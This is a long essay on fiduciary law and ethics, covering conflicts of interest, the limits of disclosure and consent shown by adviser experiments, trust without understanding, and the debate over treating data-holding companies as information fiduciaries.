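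The trustee can apply to a court instead. In *Campbell v Walker* (1800), an English case about trustees who had bought land they held for children, the judge said this was the only way such a buyer could protect himself. A court might approve the sale if the trustee would pay more than anyone else, but someone else would first have to take over the sale on the children's behalf. A modern court would probably also want an independent valuation, which should reveal the news about the houses. However, legal fees could easily exceed the £20,000 by which the trustee's offer beats the farmland price.

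Appointing an independent trustee may be cheaper. The conflicted trustee takes no part in the trust's side of the sale, and the independent trustee, who has no ties to him, decides whether to sell the field, to whom and for how much. The trust's terms or a court should authorise this arrangement, because otherwise the ban on self-dealing may still apply to the buyer. He cannot avoid the ban by resigning the day before the sale, since he would still be using what he learned as trustee. The independent trustee needs her own valuer and all the information the buyer has, or she will approve the price knowing as little as the beneficiaries.

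If neither a court nor an independent trustee approves the sale, the trustee must not buy. The trust can keep the field or sell it to a stranger. The family may then lose £20,000 if the council never allows the houses.

Agents face the same difficulty when a principal loses mental capacity. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority normally ends once he has notice that the loss is permanent, but a written document can allow it to continue. Relatives often use such documents to manage the affairs of someone with dementia. The agent can then still act for the principal, but the principal can no longer consent to a conflict. Unless the document already permits the transaction, the agent's safest course is to ask a court to approve it.

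### How people respond to disclosure

Section 8.06 assumes that a competent adult who learns of a conflict can protect herself. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), the best-known test of that assumption, found that disclosure could leave people worse off. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full design and results.

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and assigned each to be an estimator or an adviser. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more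 when the estimator guessed too high. Only one of these two groups disclosed the conflict, in a large, bold note under the suggestion.

| Average per jar | Interests aligned | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
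| Gap between guess and suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may have felt morally free to exaggerate because the other person had been warned, or may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Estimators moved further from the advice, but by less than $2.50, while the advice rose by $4. Their errors grew significantly, and their earnings fell, though the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

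Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin task. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought their estimates closer to the true value, which is why a hidden conflict did not reduce accuracy in the table. When the researchers corrected for this by measuring errors against the private estimates of advisers with aligned interests, the average error was $3.41 with aligned interests, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

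A follow-up with 261 people used four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. On average, advisers with aligned interests suggested about $204,000, while those with a conflict suggested $236,137 if it was hidden and $255,394 if they had to disclose it. Sunita Sah, a Cornell professor, later repeated the experiment and again found more biased advice after disclosure. She found little sign that disclosure by itself changed the accuracy of the guesses, but when she pooled her data with the original data, people who received a disclosure earned less.

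*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated the coin task online, using photographs of jars and advice copied from the averages in the original study. People with a biased adviser made errors 34 per cent larger when they received a disclosure. Because the advice came from the earlier study, this result confirms only that listeners fail to correct for the extra exaggeration, not that advisers exaggerate more.

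All these experiments tested disclosures much less detailed than the Restatement requires. An agent bound by section 8.06 would have had to reveal that the jars held between $10 and $30, and probably what he thought each one was worth. The results are therefore better evidence about the one-line notices companies commonly use than about informed consent in the legal sense.

Disclosing a conflict can also make advice harder to refuse. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth less than half as much as the other. Advisers earned a reward only if the other person picked the worse lottery. When advisers recommended it without mentioning the reward, 52 per cent of people followed the recommendation. When advisers disclosed the reward, 81 per cent did, even though they trusted the advice less, because they did not want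 to deprive the adviser of the money. In further experiments, compliance fell from 84 to 52 per cent when people learned of the conflict from someone else, and from 88 to 50 per cent when they could change their minds after the adviser had left.

The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, tried to apply these lessons. It sent patients a letter before their appointments if their doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth $20,000 or more. In a randomised trial with about 1,900 patients, 57 per cent of those surveyed knew about their doctor's conflict, but the letter had no detectable effect on trust or missed appointments. Sah suspects that patients wanted to keep trusting doctors they could not easily replace. Some may also have been right not to worry, since a patient's trust does not show whether the treatment was good.

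Other researchers have found disclosure harmless or helpful. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss several more favourable results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and listeners got feedback. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, as did Sah where professional norms put clients first.

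Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unusually easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so feedback exposed anyone who strayed outside it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a listener who asked for a penalty got one automatically if the advice was bad. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but Church and Kuang concede that real investors often cannot tell bias from bad luck. Many people who rely on fiduciaries have the same difficulty. A trustee can undervalue a field by £30,000 and still look honest, so he is in a similar position to the advisers in the coin experiment.

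The evidence is more encouraging when people have someone else to ask. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) identifies showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side as one remedy when they don't discount biased advice enough. Robertson likewise found that disclosure improved people's decisions when unbiased advisers were also available. But people were poor judges of when they needed a second opinion, so he favours making one mandatory or subsidising it. Some American states already require older homeowners to get independent advice before taking out a reverse mortgage, a loan against the value of their home.

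### Whether a principal can waive loyalty

Consent under section 8.06 excuses particular conduct. A general waiver would remove the duty of loyalty in advance, and scholars disagree about whether the law should allow that.

Easterbrook and Fischel (1993), in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty*, treat fiduciary duty as a default contract term that replaces detailed terms when the work would cost too much to specify and monitor. In their view it has no special moral status, so parties who prefer a different term may agree on one. A client might sensibly accept an adviser who earns commissions, for example, because he charges her no fee.

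Others hold that part of the duty cannot be waived. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the English Court of Appeal upheld a clause that protected trustees from liability even for gross negligence. But it held that no clause could remove the duty to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries, because without that duty there would be no trust. Sitkoff shares Easterbrook and Fischel's contract theory but accepts that the duty has a mandatory core, partly because this protects principals who do not understand what they are giving up. DeMott calls loyalty a "sticky" default, which parties can change only by meeting strict conditions.

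The disagreement affects anyone who clicks through terms of service. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a user who tells an AI agent to plan and book a two-week trip to Bora Bora. Suppose the company offering the software owes her loyalty, its terms mention possible payments from "travel partners", and the software books a hotel that pays the company 15 per cent.

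On Easterbrook and Fischel's view, her click permits the commission as long as the terms form a valid contract. Under section 8.06 it probably does not, because the terms do not state how much hotels pay or whether the payments influence the choice. A notice that gave the rates and said that they affected the ranking would be more likely to make her consent valid, since hotel bookings are a predictable type of transaction. If some core of the duty of loyalty cannot be waived, even that notice would not let the company book a hotel it knew was wrong for her for the sake of a high commission.

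A well-advised company might avoid asking for consent. DeMott points out that consent to a breach requires full disclosure, but an agreement about what the agent has undertaken to do does not. In *Mickle v Christie's* (2002), an auction house sold an unsigned painting as the work of Carl Wimar, then cancelled the sale when experts doubted the attribution. The owners claimed disloyalty and lost. Their contract gave Christie's sole discretion to cancel, which put the decision outside its fiduciary duties. Terms of service could similarly state that the company does not act for the user when it chooses between hotels. The user would then lose her protection without anyone having to explain the conflict to her.

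Easterbrook and Fischel's argument is convincing when a pension fund negotiates with a bank through lawyers. It is much weaker for someone who clicks "agree", because Easterbrook and Fischel themselves say the duty exists where the principal cannot easily specify or monitor the work. She does not know enough to estimate what the company would do once freed from the duty, so she cannot judge what a waiver is worth. Banning waivers also has drawbacks, since some services that depend on commissions would start charging fees or close.

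### Why pension savers cannot consent

Under ERISA, the American pension statute, a saver's consent does not excuse self-dealing. The statute forbids a plan's fiduciary to deal with plan assets for his own account, to act for someone whose interests are adverse to the plan's, or to take payments from those who do business with the plan. If an investment manager persuaded every worker in a factory to sign a form letting him sell his own building to their pension plan, the sale would still be a prohibited transaction. The statute also voids most terms that would relieve a fiduciary of responsibility, although workers can settle claims about past breaches.

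The Department of Labor can grant exemptions beyond those in the statute if it finds that they are workable, in the interests of the plan and its members, and protective of their rights. A 1977 exemption lets a fiduciary put plan money into mutual funds that it also manages if, among other conditions, a second, independent fiduciary approves the investment after receiving details of the fees. This means that an expert who can refuse the investment, rather than the saver, has to understand the conflict.

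This suits a large pension plan, where one worker's consent could affect everyone else's money. But it also prevents savers from accepting a conflicted deal that would benefit them, unless an exemption covers it.

### What to do about a conflict

A fiduciary who notices a conflict should first try to remove it, because the principal then has nothing new to understand. The trustee can decide not to buy the field, and an adviser can refuse a commission or pass it on to the client.

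A fiduciary who cannot remove a conflict of interest should hand the decision to an independent trustee, a court or a disinterested colleague. Whoever takes over must have all the relevant information and be able to refuse without losing anything.

The fiduciary should seek consent only if neither is possible, because consent puts the burden back on the principal. The experiments suggest that someone else should tell her about the conflict before she hears the recommendation. She should have access to independent advice, answer in private and be able to change her mind. The request should give a money figure for what he stands to gain. If she cannot consent, or refuses, he must decline to act in the matter.

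Several signs suggest that a consent is worthless:

- The principal cannot explain in her own words what the fiduciary gains and what she might lose.
- All her information came from the fiduciary, including any valuation.
- She agreed in front of him, or had no time to ask anyone else.
- She would have lost a service she needed if she had refused.
- The wording covers any conflict that may ever arise.

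Consent can be legally invalid if the disclosure leaves out facts or uses blanket wording. Consent given under pressure may be legally valid but offer little protection. A company that asks thousands of customers for consent can also count how many refuse. If hardly anyone refuses, even when the commission is large, the customers are probably not weighing the conflict.

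## Deciding when loyalty is enough without understanding

A principal must understand a conflict of interest to consent to it, but fiduciary law does not require her to understand the fiduciary's decisions. Whether she can safely do without that understanding depends on what she would have used it for.

Understanding protects a person's interests, because someone who can follow a decision can spot a bad one and refuse it. It also makes the decision her own. Suppose a surgeon removes a patient's tonsils while she is under anaesthetic for another operation. The tonsils needed to come out, the surgeon did it well, and there was no charge. Her interests have not suffered, but she has a serious complaint because nobody asked her.

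Plato thought that the sick should submit to doctors, and citizens to those able to govern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* observes that most people now reject both ideas, but that the case against submitting to doctors is less obvious. A crowd of voters may be wiser than one expert, but a patient is one person who knows less than her doctors, and she can still veto a treatment they all recommend. That veto would be hard to defend if consent existed only to protect patients' health.

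A loyal fiduciary can provide much of the protection the principal needs. His decisions can also count as hers, depending on what she decided when she gave him the power.

### Why relying on someone else can be reasonable

Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, complained that moral philosophers had concentrated on contracts between equals and neglected the trust people place in those with power over them. She analyses trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with something she values, and gives the other some discretion in looking after it. Trust also depends on the other person's goodwill, which mere reliance does not. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits as a clock, and might have felt disappointed but not betrayed if he had slept in one day.

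On this account, it is normal not to know the details. Baier points out that only a competent plumber could list the methods a plumber may use. In a later article, which *The Moral Weight of Trust* quotes, she makes the stronger claim that only people with limited knowledge can trust at all.

Her main example is an old-fashioned father who leaves the care of his children to their mother. His trust is sensible if he has reason to think she is looking after the good he cares about, even when he does not fully understand or approve of how she does it. It would be foolish if he had evidence that she was pursuing something else. He therefore needs to know much more about her aims than about her methods. The risk is that a disloyal person who has discretion can pass off a betrayal as an honest mistake.

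Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, makes a related argument about belief. Suppose a doctor has evidence about the cause of a patient's irregular heartbeat, and the patient has none. Hardwig argues that the patient can rationally believe the diagnosis if she has good reasons to think the doctor has good reasons for it, even if she could not run the tests, assess the results or follow the explanation. Otherwise, he says, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more.

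Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who looked through more than two million photographs and identified 47 events involving charmed particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number in the paper.

Hardwig allows that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These objections matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments directly. A layperson cannot do this, so the expert's motives are among the few things she can assess. The duty of loyalty therefore has a clear purpose, because it addresses her reasonable grounds for refusing to defer.

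But Hardwig is writing about belief, and a patient who believes a diagnosis can still refuse the treatment. A fiduciary may be able to sell the principal's house, and superior knowledge alone doesn't justify that power.

Understanding would not remove the need for trust. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that informed consent "presupposes and expresses trust". Someone deciding whether to have an operation or buy a car often relies on a surgeon or a knowledgeable colleague to explain the information. O'Neill thinks consent matters because it shows that nobody deceived or coerced the person who gave it. She doubts that it matters because it secures independent choice, since it is just as important when people choose timidly or without thinking. If she is right, a person can make a decision her own with less understanding than one might expect.

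### Whose power the fiduciary uses

Miller (2013), in *Justifying Fiduciary Duties*, describes fiduciary power as authority derived from the legal capacity of the beneficiary, or of a benefactor such as the person who set up a trust. When an agent sells his principal's house, he exercises her capacity to sell it. Miller justifies the duty of loyalty on the ground that it secures her exclusive claim to that power. On this view, an agent who uses the power for himself takes something of hers even if she loses no money.

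This suggests that a fiduciary's loyalty is not enough to make a decision the principal's own. The decision is hers because she granted the power for a purpose she chose, and loyalty ties the fiduciary's later decisions to that purpose. If a benefactor granted the power, as in *Keech*, the beneficiary did not choose the purpose, so a loyal trustee can protect her interests but cannot make decisions that count as hers.

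Smith (2018), in *Prescriptive Fiduciary Duties*, reaches a similar position from the case law. Because a fiduciary holds powers on behalf of someone else, he can properly use them only in what he believes to be that person's best interests. A court can set aside a decision he made for an improper reason, even if he had no conflict of interest and made no profit. He generally may not delegate his powers or commit himself to using them in a particular way, because the principal is entitled to the fiduciary's own judgement at the time. The duty has limits, however. A client who tells his lawyer "Give me all your money" would benefit from getting it but has no right to it.

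Theorists disagree about who holds this kind of power. Tamar Frankel's *Fiduciary Law* (1983), which Miller quotes, includes bailees, who look after other people's goods. Smith excludes them. In his example, someone who agrees to keep a valuable letter safe is a bailee, while someone who agrees to bank a cheque and hold the money separately is a trustee. Bailees do not usually have discretionary legal powers, so Smith sees no need to apply the conflict rules to them. His distinction is more useful here because the owner of a letter can see whether she got it back, and so hardly needs loyalty as a substitute for understanding.

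### Conaglen's narrower view

Matthew Conaglen's *Fiduciary Loyalty* (2010) gives loyalty a smaller role. As Smith describes the argument, the only duties peculiar to fiduciaries are to avoid conflicts and to take no unauthorised profits. Both exist to make fiduciaries more likely to perform their other duties. For example, a trustee has a duty to invest carefully, and the ban on conflicts removes a temptation to neglect it. If Conaglen is right, loyalty is worth little without those other duties, because a fiduciary who has undertaken to do almost nothing can avoid every conflict and still be of no use to the principal.

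Smith objects that the law is meant to get everyone to perform their duties, so this purpose does not explain why fiduciaries face special rules, or why those rules ban conflicts instead of, say, tripling the damages. He also points out that fiduciaries must give up their profits even if they have breached no other duty, as in *Keech* and *Boardman*, and compares this to punishing the innocent to deter others. The comparison seems too strong. A driver who breaks the speed limit must pay the fine even if she hurts nobody, and few people think this unjust, because the limit exists to prevent dangerous situations. Conaglen could defend the ban on conflicts in the same way.

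Smith's point about idle fiduciaries is more persuasive. Australia's High Court has adopted the view that fiduciary duties only forbid conduct and never require it. If so, a trustee who stays at home and ignores the trust is not disloyal. Smith thinks he is, because he has consciously ignored interests he was bound to serve. The beneficiary could sue him for lack of care on either view. But Conaglen's view is the safer guide when deciding whether to rely on a fiduciary, because someone who follows it will ask what the fiduciary has undertaken to do.

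### Five objections

Loyal people make mistakes, and a devoted nephew can still ruin his aunt. In *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures, Baier says that trusting someone involves believing in their competence as well as their goodwill. The best reply is that the aunt might have done worse by herself. Hardwig argues that even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than a layperson's.

An example shows when this reply holds. Suppose a saver would choose well half the time on her own. Her adviser would choose well 90 per cent of the time if loyal, and she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he is. Even if he would always choose badly when disloyal, relying on him gives her a 72 per cent chance of a good choice (0.9 × 0.8). If he would choose well only 60 per cent of the time when loyal, her chance falls to 48 per cent, and she would do slightly better alone. If he would choose well less than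 half the time when loyal, she would do better alone even if she were certain of his loyalty.

That calculation assumes the 80 per cent figure, and the saver needs evidence for it. Hardwig admits that a layperson can expose only the more obvious quacks, and that asking one expert about another merely extends her dependence on experts. O'Neill doubts that more disclosure would help, because people cannot check or sort most of what they receive. She recommends "intelligent accountability", in which professionals account for their work to independent people with the time and experience to judge it.

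This is a good reply, but the saver must then trust the people who do the judging. O'Neill concedes that there is no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians. But independent checks can be useful without being conclusive, because a trustee who steals from a fund has to deceive the auditor and the regulator as well as the saver. That is much harder if both verify what he tells them.

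A fiduciary may also not know what the principal's interests are. In Baier's example, the father can trust the mother despite disagreements about how to bring up the children, but not if her idea of a healthy upbringing is radically different from his. Setting a measurable target to solve this can create perverse incentives. O'Neill describes how targets can give schools reason to pick easier exams, and hospitals reason to favour whichever procedures shorten waiting lists fastest.

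On the legal view, a fiduciary need only use his honest judgement about how to serve the purpose of his power. That is enough when people disagree about means. But suppose a saver would accept a smaller pension to avoid owning tobacco shares. If her trustee buys them for their returns without asking her, he has chosen her aims for her, even if he acted unselfishly. He should ask, since people can say what they want from their money without knowing anything about investment.

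Someone can also be well served and still subject to another person's will. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination, and their standard example is a slave with a kind master. Baier imagines a stranger who seizes her from behind in a library, does her no harm, and explains that it was a lesson in being more careful. She would want to know why her long-term safety was any of the stranger's business.

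Miller and Smith can reply that a fiduciary is unlike a master because the power he uses is not his own and he may not use it as he pleases. He must also stay within the limits of what the principal entrusted to him. Baier's example of overstepping is a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. The reply is convincing if the principal can end the arrangement, and weaker if she cannot. Smith notes that parents' legal powers shrink as their children become able to decide for themselves. A guardian who went on making decisions for a capable adult would dominate her even if he always decided well.

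Under Baier's moral test, a trust relationship is bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. A husband who secretly counts on his wife's fear of poverty fails the test, because she would try to escape her dependence once she realised. Relying on a fiduciary's liability in court passes more easily, because both sides know about it from the start. But Baier says that anyone who relies on fear alone should cut the other person's discretion to almost nothing. Penalties are therefore a poor basis for granting wide powers to someone whose goodwill is in doubt.

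Finally, some outcomes cannot be undone. A court can reverse the sale of a field but not the demolition of a house or the amputation of a leg, and a trustee who has lost millions may have no money left to pay compensation. A person who understood what was about to happen could have refused, although understanding would not make these losses reversible, and delay can also do permanent harm.

The best reply is to divide the power. The fiduciary can make reversible decisions, but permanent ones need the agreement of the principal or someone independent. To use a veto well, the principal needs to know what would become permanent and why the fiduciary thinks it worthwhile. That is still a lot to ask in some cases, but it is less than she would need to know to make the whole decision herself.

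### What the principal still has to understand

Agreeing to one thing does not mean agreeing to another, however closely related, as with consent to a conflict. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, explains that this is because people consent to specific propositions. A saver who agrees that a trustee may invest her money has not agreed to buy shares in a particular mine. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that consent can never be fully specific, and treat it as a way to waive particular rights and obligations within limits.

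The saver's consent therefore has to be to the grant of power itself. She can understand that grant without understanding any of the purchases the trustee goes on to make, provided she knows:

- who will hold the power, and whether he can pass it on to anyone else;
- what he may do with it, and what he may not;
- what it is for, in words she would use herself;
- how she can take it back, how long that takes and what it costs;
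- where she can complain if he misuses it, and what she could recover.

If she is wrong about any of these, she has authorised something different from what she had in mind. She should also be able to check them with someone other than the fiduciary. O'Neill argues that consent provides a basis for trust only when people can test the information for themselves, and a short list is much easier to test than a long prospectus.

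### A saver and her pension

Suppose a 30-year-old nurse starts paying £200 a month into a pension. By 65 she will have paid in £84,000. A board of trustees chooses the investments, and she does not know how to compare a bond with a share. She can transfer her savings to another scheme, but she cannot spend them until she retires.

She can find out everything on the list in an afternoon. The scheme exists to give her an income in old age. Its trustees may invest the money but may not lend it to her employer, and an ombudsman hears complaints. An outside auditor checks the accounts, and she can compare the scheme's returns with those of similar schemes over ten years, which is long enough to reduce the effect of luck. Loyal and careful trustees will probably protect her better than her own efforts would.

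She also made the important decisions herself: whether to save, for what purpose and with which trustees. She had no opinion about the individual bonds, so it is hard to see what she has lost by not choosing them.

Suppose that when she turns 65 the trustees want to spend her whole fund on an annuity, which pays a fixed income until she dies and cannot be cancelled. Whether this is a good idea depends on her health, whether she wants to leave money to anyone, and how much she worries about running out. Even entirely loyal trustees may not know these things, so she should make this decision herself, with independent advice, even though annuities are no easier to understand than bonds.

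### A power whose consequences nobody can describe

Imagine an island's council gives a board of ecologists the power to release any engineered organism they think will rid the island of malaria. None of the ecologists has a financial stake, and everyone rightly believes they are loyal. But nobody can predict how a release would affect the island's other species over the next fifty years.

This differs from an ordinary unforeseen event. Baier describes trusting a child to post a letter in Washington on Inauguration Day, when the mailboxes are sealed. The parent did not expect the sealed mailboxes, but knows what the letter is for and can rely on the child to do something sensible, such as bringing it home. The council does not know what a sensible response would be, because the release might have effects of a kind nobody has thought of.

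The council cannot rely on Hardwig's argument either, because it requires a chain of appeals to authority to end with someone who has the evidence. The council can defer to the ecologists, who can defer to geneticists, but if nobody knows what the organism will do, the chain never reaches such a person. The board's loyalty makes a corrupt release unlikely, but it does not prevent a release made in ignorance. The council also has not consented to the consequences in O'Neill's sense, since it could not have described them.

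The council could grant smaller powers in stages. The board might first test an organism in a sealed laboratory and then on an uninhabited islet, with its authority lapsing after each stage unless the council renewed it. Each trial would give the council results to consider before it granted more power. But people would go on dying of malaria during the trials, and an organism that was harmless on the islet might still do damage on the main island. The council could reasonably decide to take the risk sooner, but the board's loyalty would not reduce that risk.

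### Criteria for judging a case

It is reasonable to rely on loyalty without understanding when five conditions hold:

- The purpose is clear enough that two people reading the grant separately would usually agree on whether a decision served it.
- The principal's interests are separable from the fiduciary's own and from those of anyone else he serves. Older members of a pension scheme may want income while younger ones want growth, so their trustees also need a rule for treating them fairly.
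- Someone other than the fiduciary has evidence that he is competent at this particular task.
- The principal can reverse the decision, or take back the power, before a serious loss becomes permanent.
- An outside enforcer, who does not depend on the fiduciary, can find out what he did and hold him to account.

The nurse's investments meet all five conditions. The annuity fails the reversibility condition. It also fails the purpose condition, because "an income in old age" does not settle how much she wants to leave to her family. Releasing the organism fails the reversibility and competence conditions, since nobody has shown that they can predict its effects.

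A principal can often make up for a vague purpose by restating it, for unproven competence by starting with a small sum, and for irreversibility by keeping a veto. Inseparable interests and the lack of an enforcer are much harder to make up for. If nobody can tell whose interests a decision served, or nobody can act on the answer, she has little more than the fiduciary's word that he is loyal, and she should not give him a power that could seriously harm her.

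## Deciding whether companies that hold personal data owe loyalty

A driver who asks her phone for the best route relies on a company whose work she cannot check. She does not see the routes it rejected, what it recorded about her or who paid it. A client who relies on a lawyer knows just as little, but the lawyer owes the client a loyalty that American law does not require of the map company.

Courts are unlikely to change this on their own. In *Hopcraft*, dependence alone did not make the car dealers fiduciaries, and a map company could make the same argument. Feld noted in *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* that no American court had yet identified an "information fiduciary" under the common law. He thought the idea was more useful as a model for privacy statutes.

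### Balkin's proposal

The best-known version of the idea that companies owe loyalty to the people whose data they hold comes from Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, but he was not the first to suggest it. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, writes on TeachPrivacy that he extended fiduciary law to companies holding personal data in 2004, after Ian Kerr had applied it to online services in 2001.

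Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, starts with a trustee who manages someone's property and considers what would follow if the property were sensitive information about that person. Lawyers, doctors and accountants already hold such information as fiduciaries, and a client can sue them for using it against her. Online companies hold it too, but their obligations are mostly those in their own terms of service, which they may reserve the right to change. Balkin would forbid these companies to use data against the interests of the people it describes, even if the companies had never promised not to.

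In his view, the duties would depend on the service, the trust it invites and the dependence it creates, so Facebook would not owe exactly the same duties as a paediatrician. A company would not owe them merely because it was large, and a small company might owe them too. He also acknowledged that the limits on self-dealing might be "importantly different" for such businesses.

Balkin doubted that legislatures and courts could easily decide which companies to include, so he took up a suggestion by Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard that companies might volunteer in exchange for benefits. *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (2016), Balkin's post about an essay the two wrote for the Atlantic, describes the terms. Companies would promise to keep data secure, disclose breaches, not abuse users' trust, and share data only with those who accepted similar rules. In return, federal law would override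 many state and local privacy laws. But a company that makes its money by exploiting its users would have little reason to volunteer.

### Three duties and a free-speech argument

In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, Balkin (2020) argues that the law should impose fiduciary duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty on companies that collect and use their users' data. Suppose a dating app stores its users' messages. The duty of confidentiality would stop it from selling the messages, and the duty of care would require it to protect them from theft. The duty of loyalty would stop it from searching them for signs of loneliness so that it could charge lonely users more.

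A company can be disloyal to its users without costing them money. Techdirt's *Would You Be Tempted By This 'Grand Bargain' On Privacy?* quotes an example from Balkin and Zittrain in which Facebook's chief executive supports the Democrat in an election. In their example, Facebook should not remind its Democratic users to vote while leaving out those it expects to vote Republican.

The duties must also "run with the data", so that anyone who receives the data takes on the same obligations. Fiduciary law already holds some outsiders liable. Solove cites *Hammonds v Aetna* (1965), in which an American court held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to breach a patient's confidence.

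Balkin designed the proposal partly to survive a constitutional challenge. A company can argue that telling others what it knows about a customer is speech protected by the First Amendment. Balkin replies that a stranger who learns a client's secret might have a right to reveal it, but the client's lawyer generally does not, because of their relationship. If online companies have a similar relationship with their users, the government can restrict what they do with the data. Balkin (2016), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, claims only that this would permit "somewhat greater regulation" of online companies than of other businesses.

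Under *Smith v Maryland* (1979), people generally lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a third party. Balkin also suggests that courts might require the police to get a warrant when the third party is an information fiduciary.

### Khan and Pozen's critique

The main critics are Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, agree that online platforms need regulating but doubt that fiduciary law is the way to do it. Pozen announced the article on Balkin's blog, at Balkin's invitation, in a post titled *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019), where he called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair".

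One objection is that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Pozen quoted a Delaware ruling that directors must, within their legal discretion, "treat stockholder welfare as the only end". If arguments keep users online longer and that sells advertisements, he expects directors to put shareholders first.

Balkin (2020) replies that managers' duties to shareholders assume the company will try to obey the law, "even if this reduces shareholder value". A chemical company's directors, for example, may not poison a river even if that would be cheaper. Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, adds that the two duties would bind different parties. Directors individually owe duties to shareholders, while the company itself would owe loyalty to users, as financial conglomerates already do to some clients.

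This reply is legally sound. The ruling Pozen quotes applies only where directors have legal discretion, which a clear statute would remove. A vague statute would leave much of that discretion in place, and directors would then have good reason to interpret the duty narrowly.

A harder objection is that a company's business model can conflict with loyalty to its users. In their introduction to a symposium on the article, Khan and Pozen point out that only advertisers pay Facebook, so it has little financial reason to put users first. A trustee who wants to buy trust land can avoid a conflict of interest by not buying it, but a company funded by behavioural advertising, which uses people's past activity to choose what to show them, faces one every time it shows an advertisement. Khan and Pozen say that Balkin has explicitly ruled out dismantling that business model. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism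 About Information Fiduciaries*, likewise finds the proposal's supporters "a bit fuzzy about the details" of reconciling profit with loyalty.

Balkin's point about obeying the law shows that a legislature could ban a profitable kind of advertising, but not which kinds a loyal company would have to give up. If the law permits every kind, the duty of loyalty will not address the company's main conflict of interest, so Khan and Pozen have the stronger argument here.

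They also question the comparison with doctors. A doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms to treat her, but a social network can connect friends without tracking them across the internet. Surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it classified their interests and traits. Balkin never claimed that the two relationships were identical, and the child in *Keech* was owed loyalty without understanding the trust. But the surveys do weaken any claim that users have authorised the profiling, because people who do not know about it have not agreed to it, even if the company owes them a duty of loyalty.

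The duties are also vague. Balkin has said that companies should not act like "con artists", but, as Pozen notes, American law already forbids deceptive and unfair trading. Since 2014, Balkin has answered that statutes and regulators can adapt the duties to each kind of service, much as ERISA lists particular transactions that pension fiduciaries must avoid. This is a good answer, but it only helps once legislators or regulators have specified the duties.

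Pozen calls the free-speech benefit a "First Amendment fantasy" and says the cases most helpful to Balkin involve close personal relationships, which Facebook does not have with billions of people. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court also declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection, though it left room for laws that regulate professional conduct and affect speech only incidentally. Balkin's argument is therefore stronger for a rule against selling someone's medical history than for a rule about which posts a company may show its users.

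Finally, Khan and Pozen fear that fiduciary duties would displace stronger reforms. Calling Facebook a fiduciary suggests that it can be trusted with people's data, and its chief executive has shown interest in the idea. Khan and Pozen would rather treat dominant platforms like public utilities, with limits on the lines of business they may enter, and treat data collection like pollution, with taxes and liability for "spills". Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies* quotes their argument that limiting some firms' dominance could encourage competition on privacy.

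Balkin sees no need to choose between fiduciary duties and antitrust enforcement. He treated them as separate questions in 2014, and *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) proposes different rules for different parts of the internet. The two approaches are logically compatible, but Khan and Pozen predicted that the fiduciary approach would reduce the political appetite for antitrust cases. The government sued Google and Facebook under antitrust law in 2020, while fiduciary bills were before Congress, which is mild evidence against that prediction. No such bill has passed, so nobody knows whether a fiduciary law would have reduced the appetite for these cases.

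The pollution comparison does identify a gap that loyalty cannot fill, because a duty owed to users does not protect people who never signed up. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Balkin himself observes that people who use digital services constantly inform on their friends and relatives.

### Data loyalty as a statute

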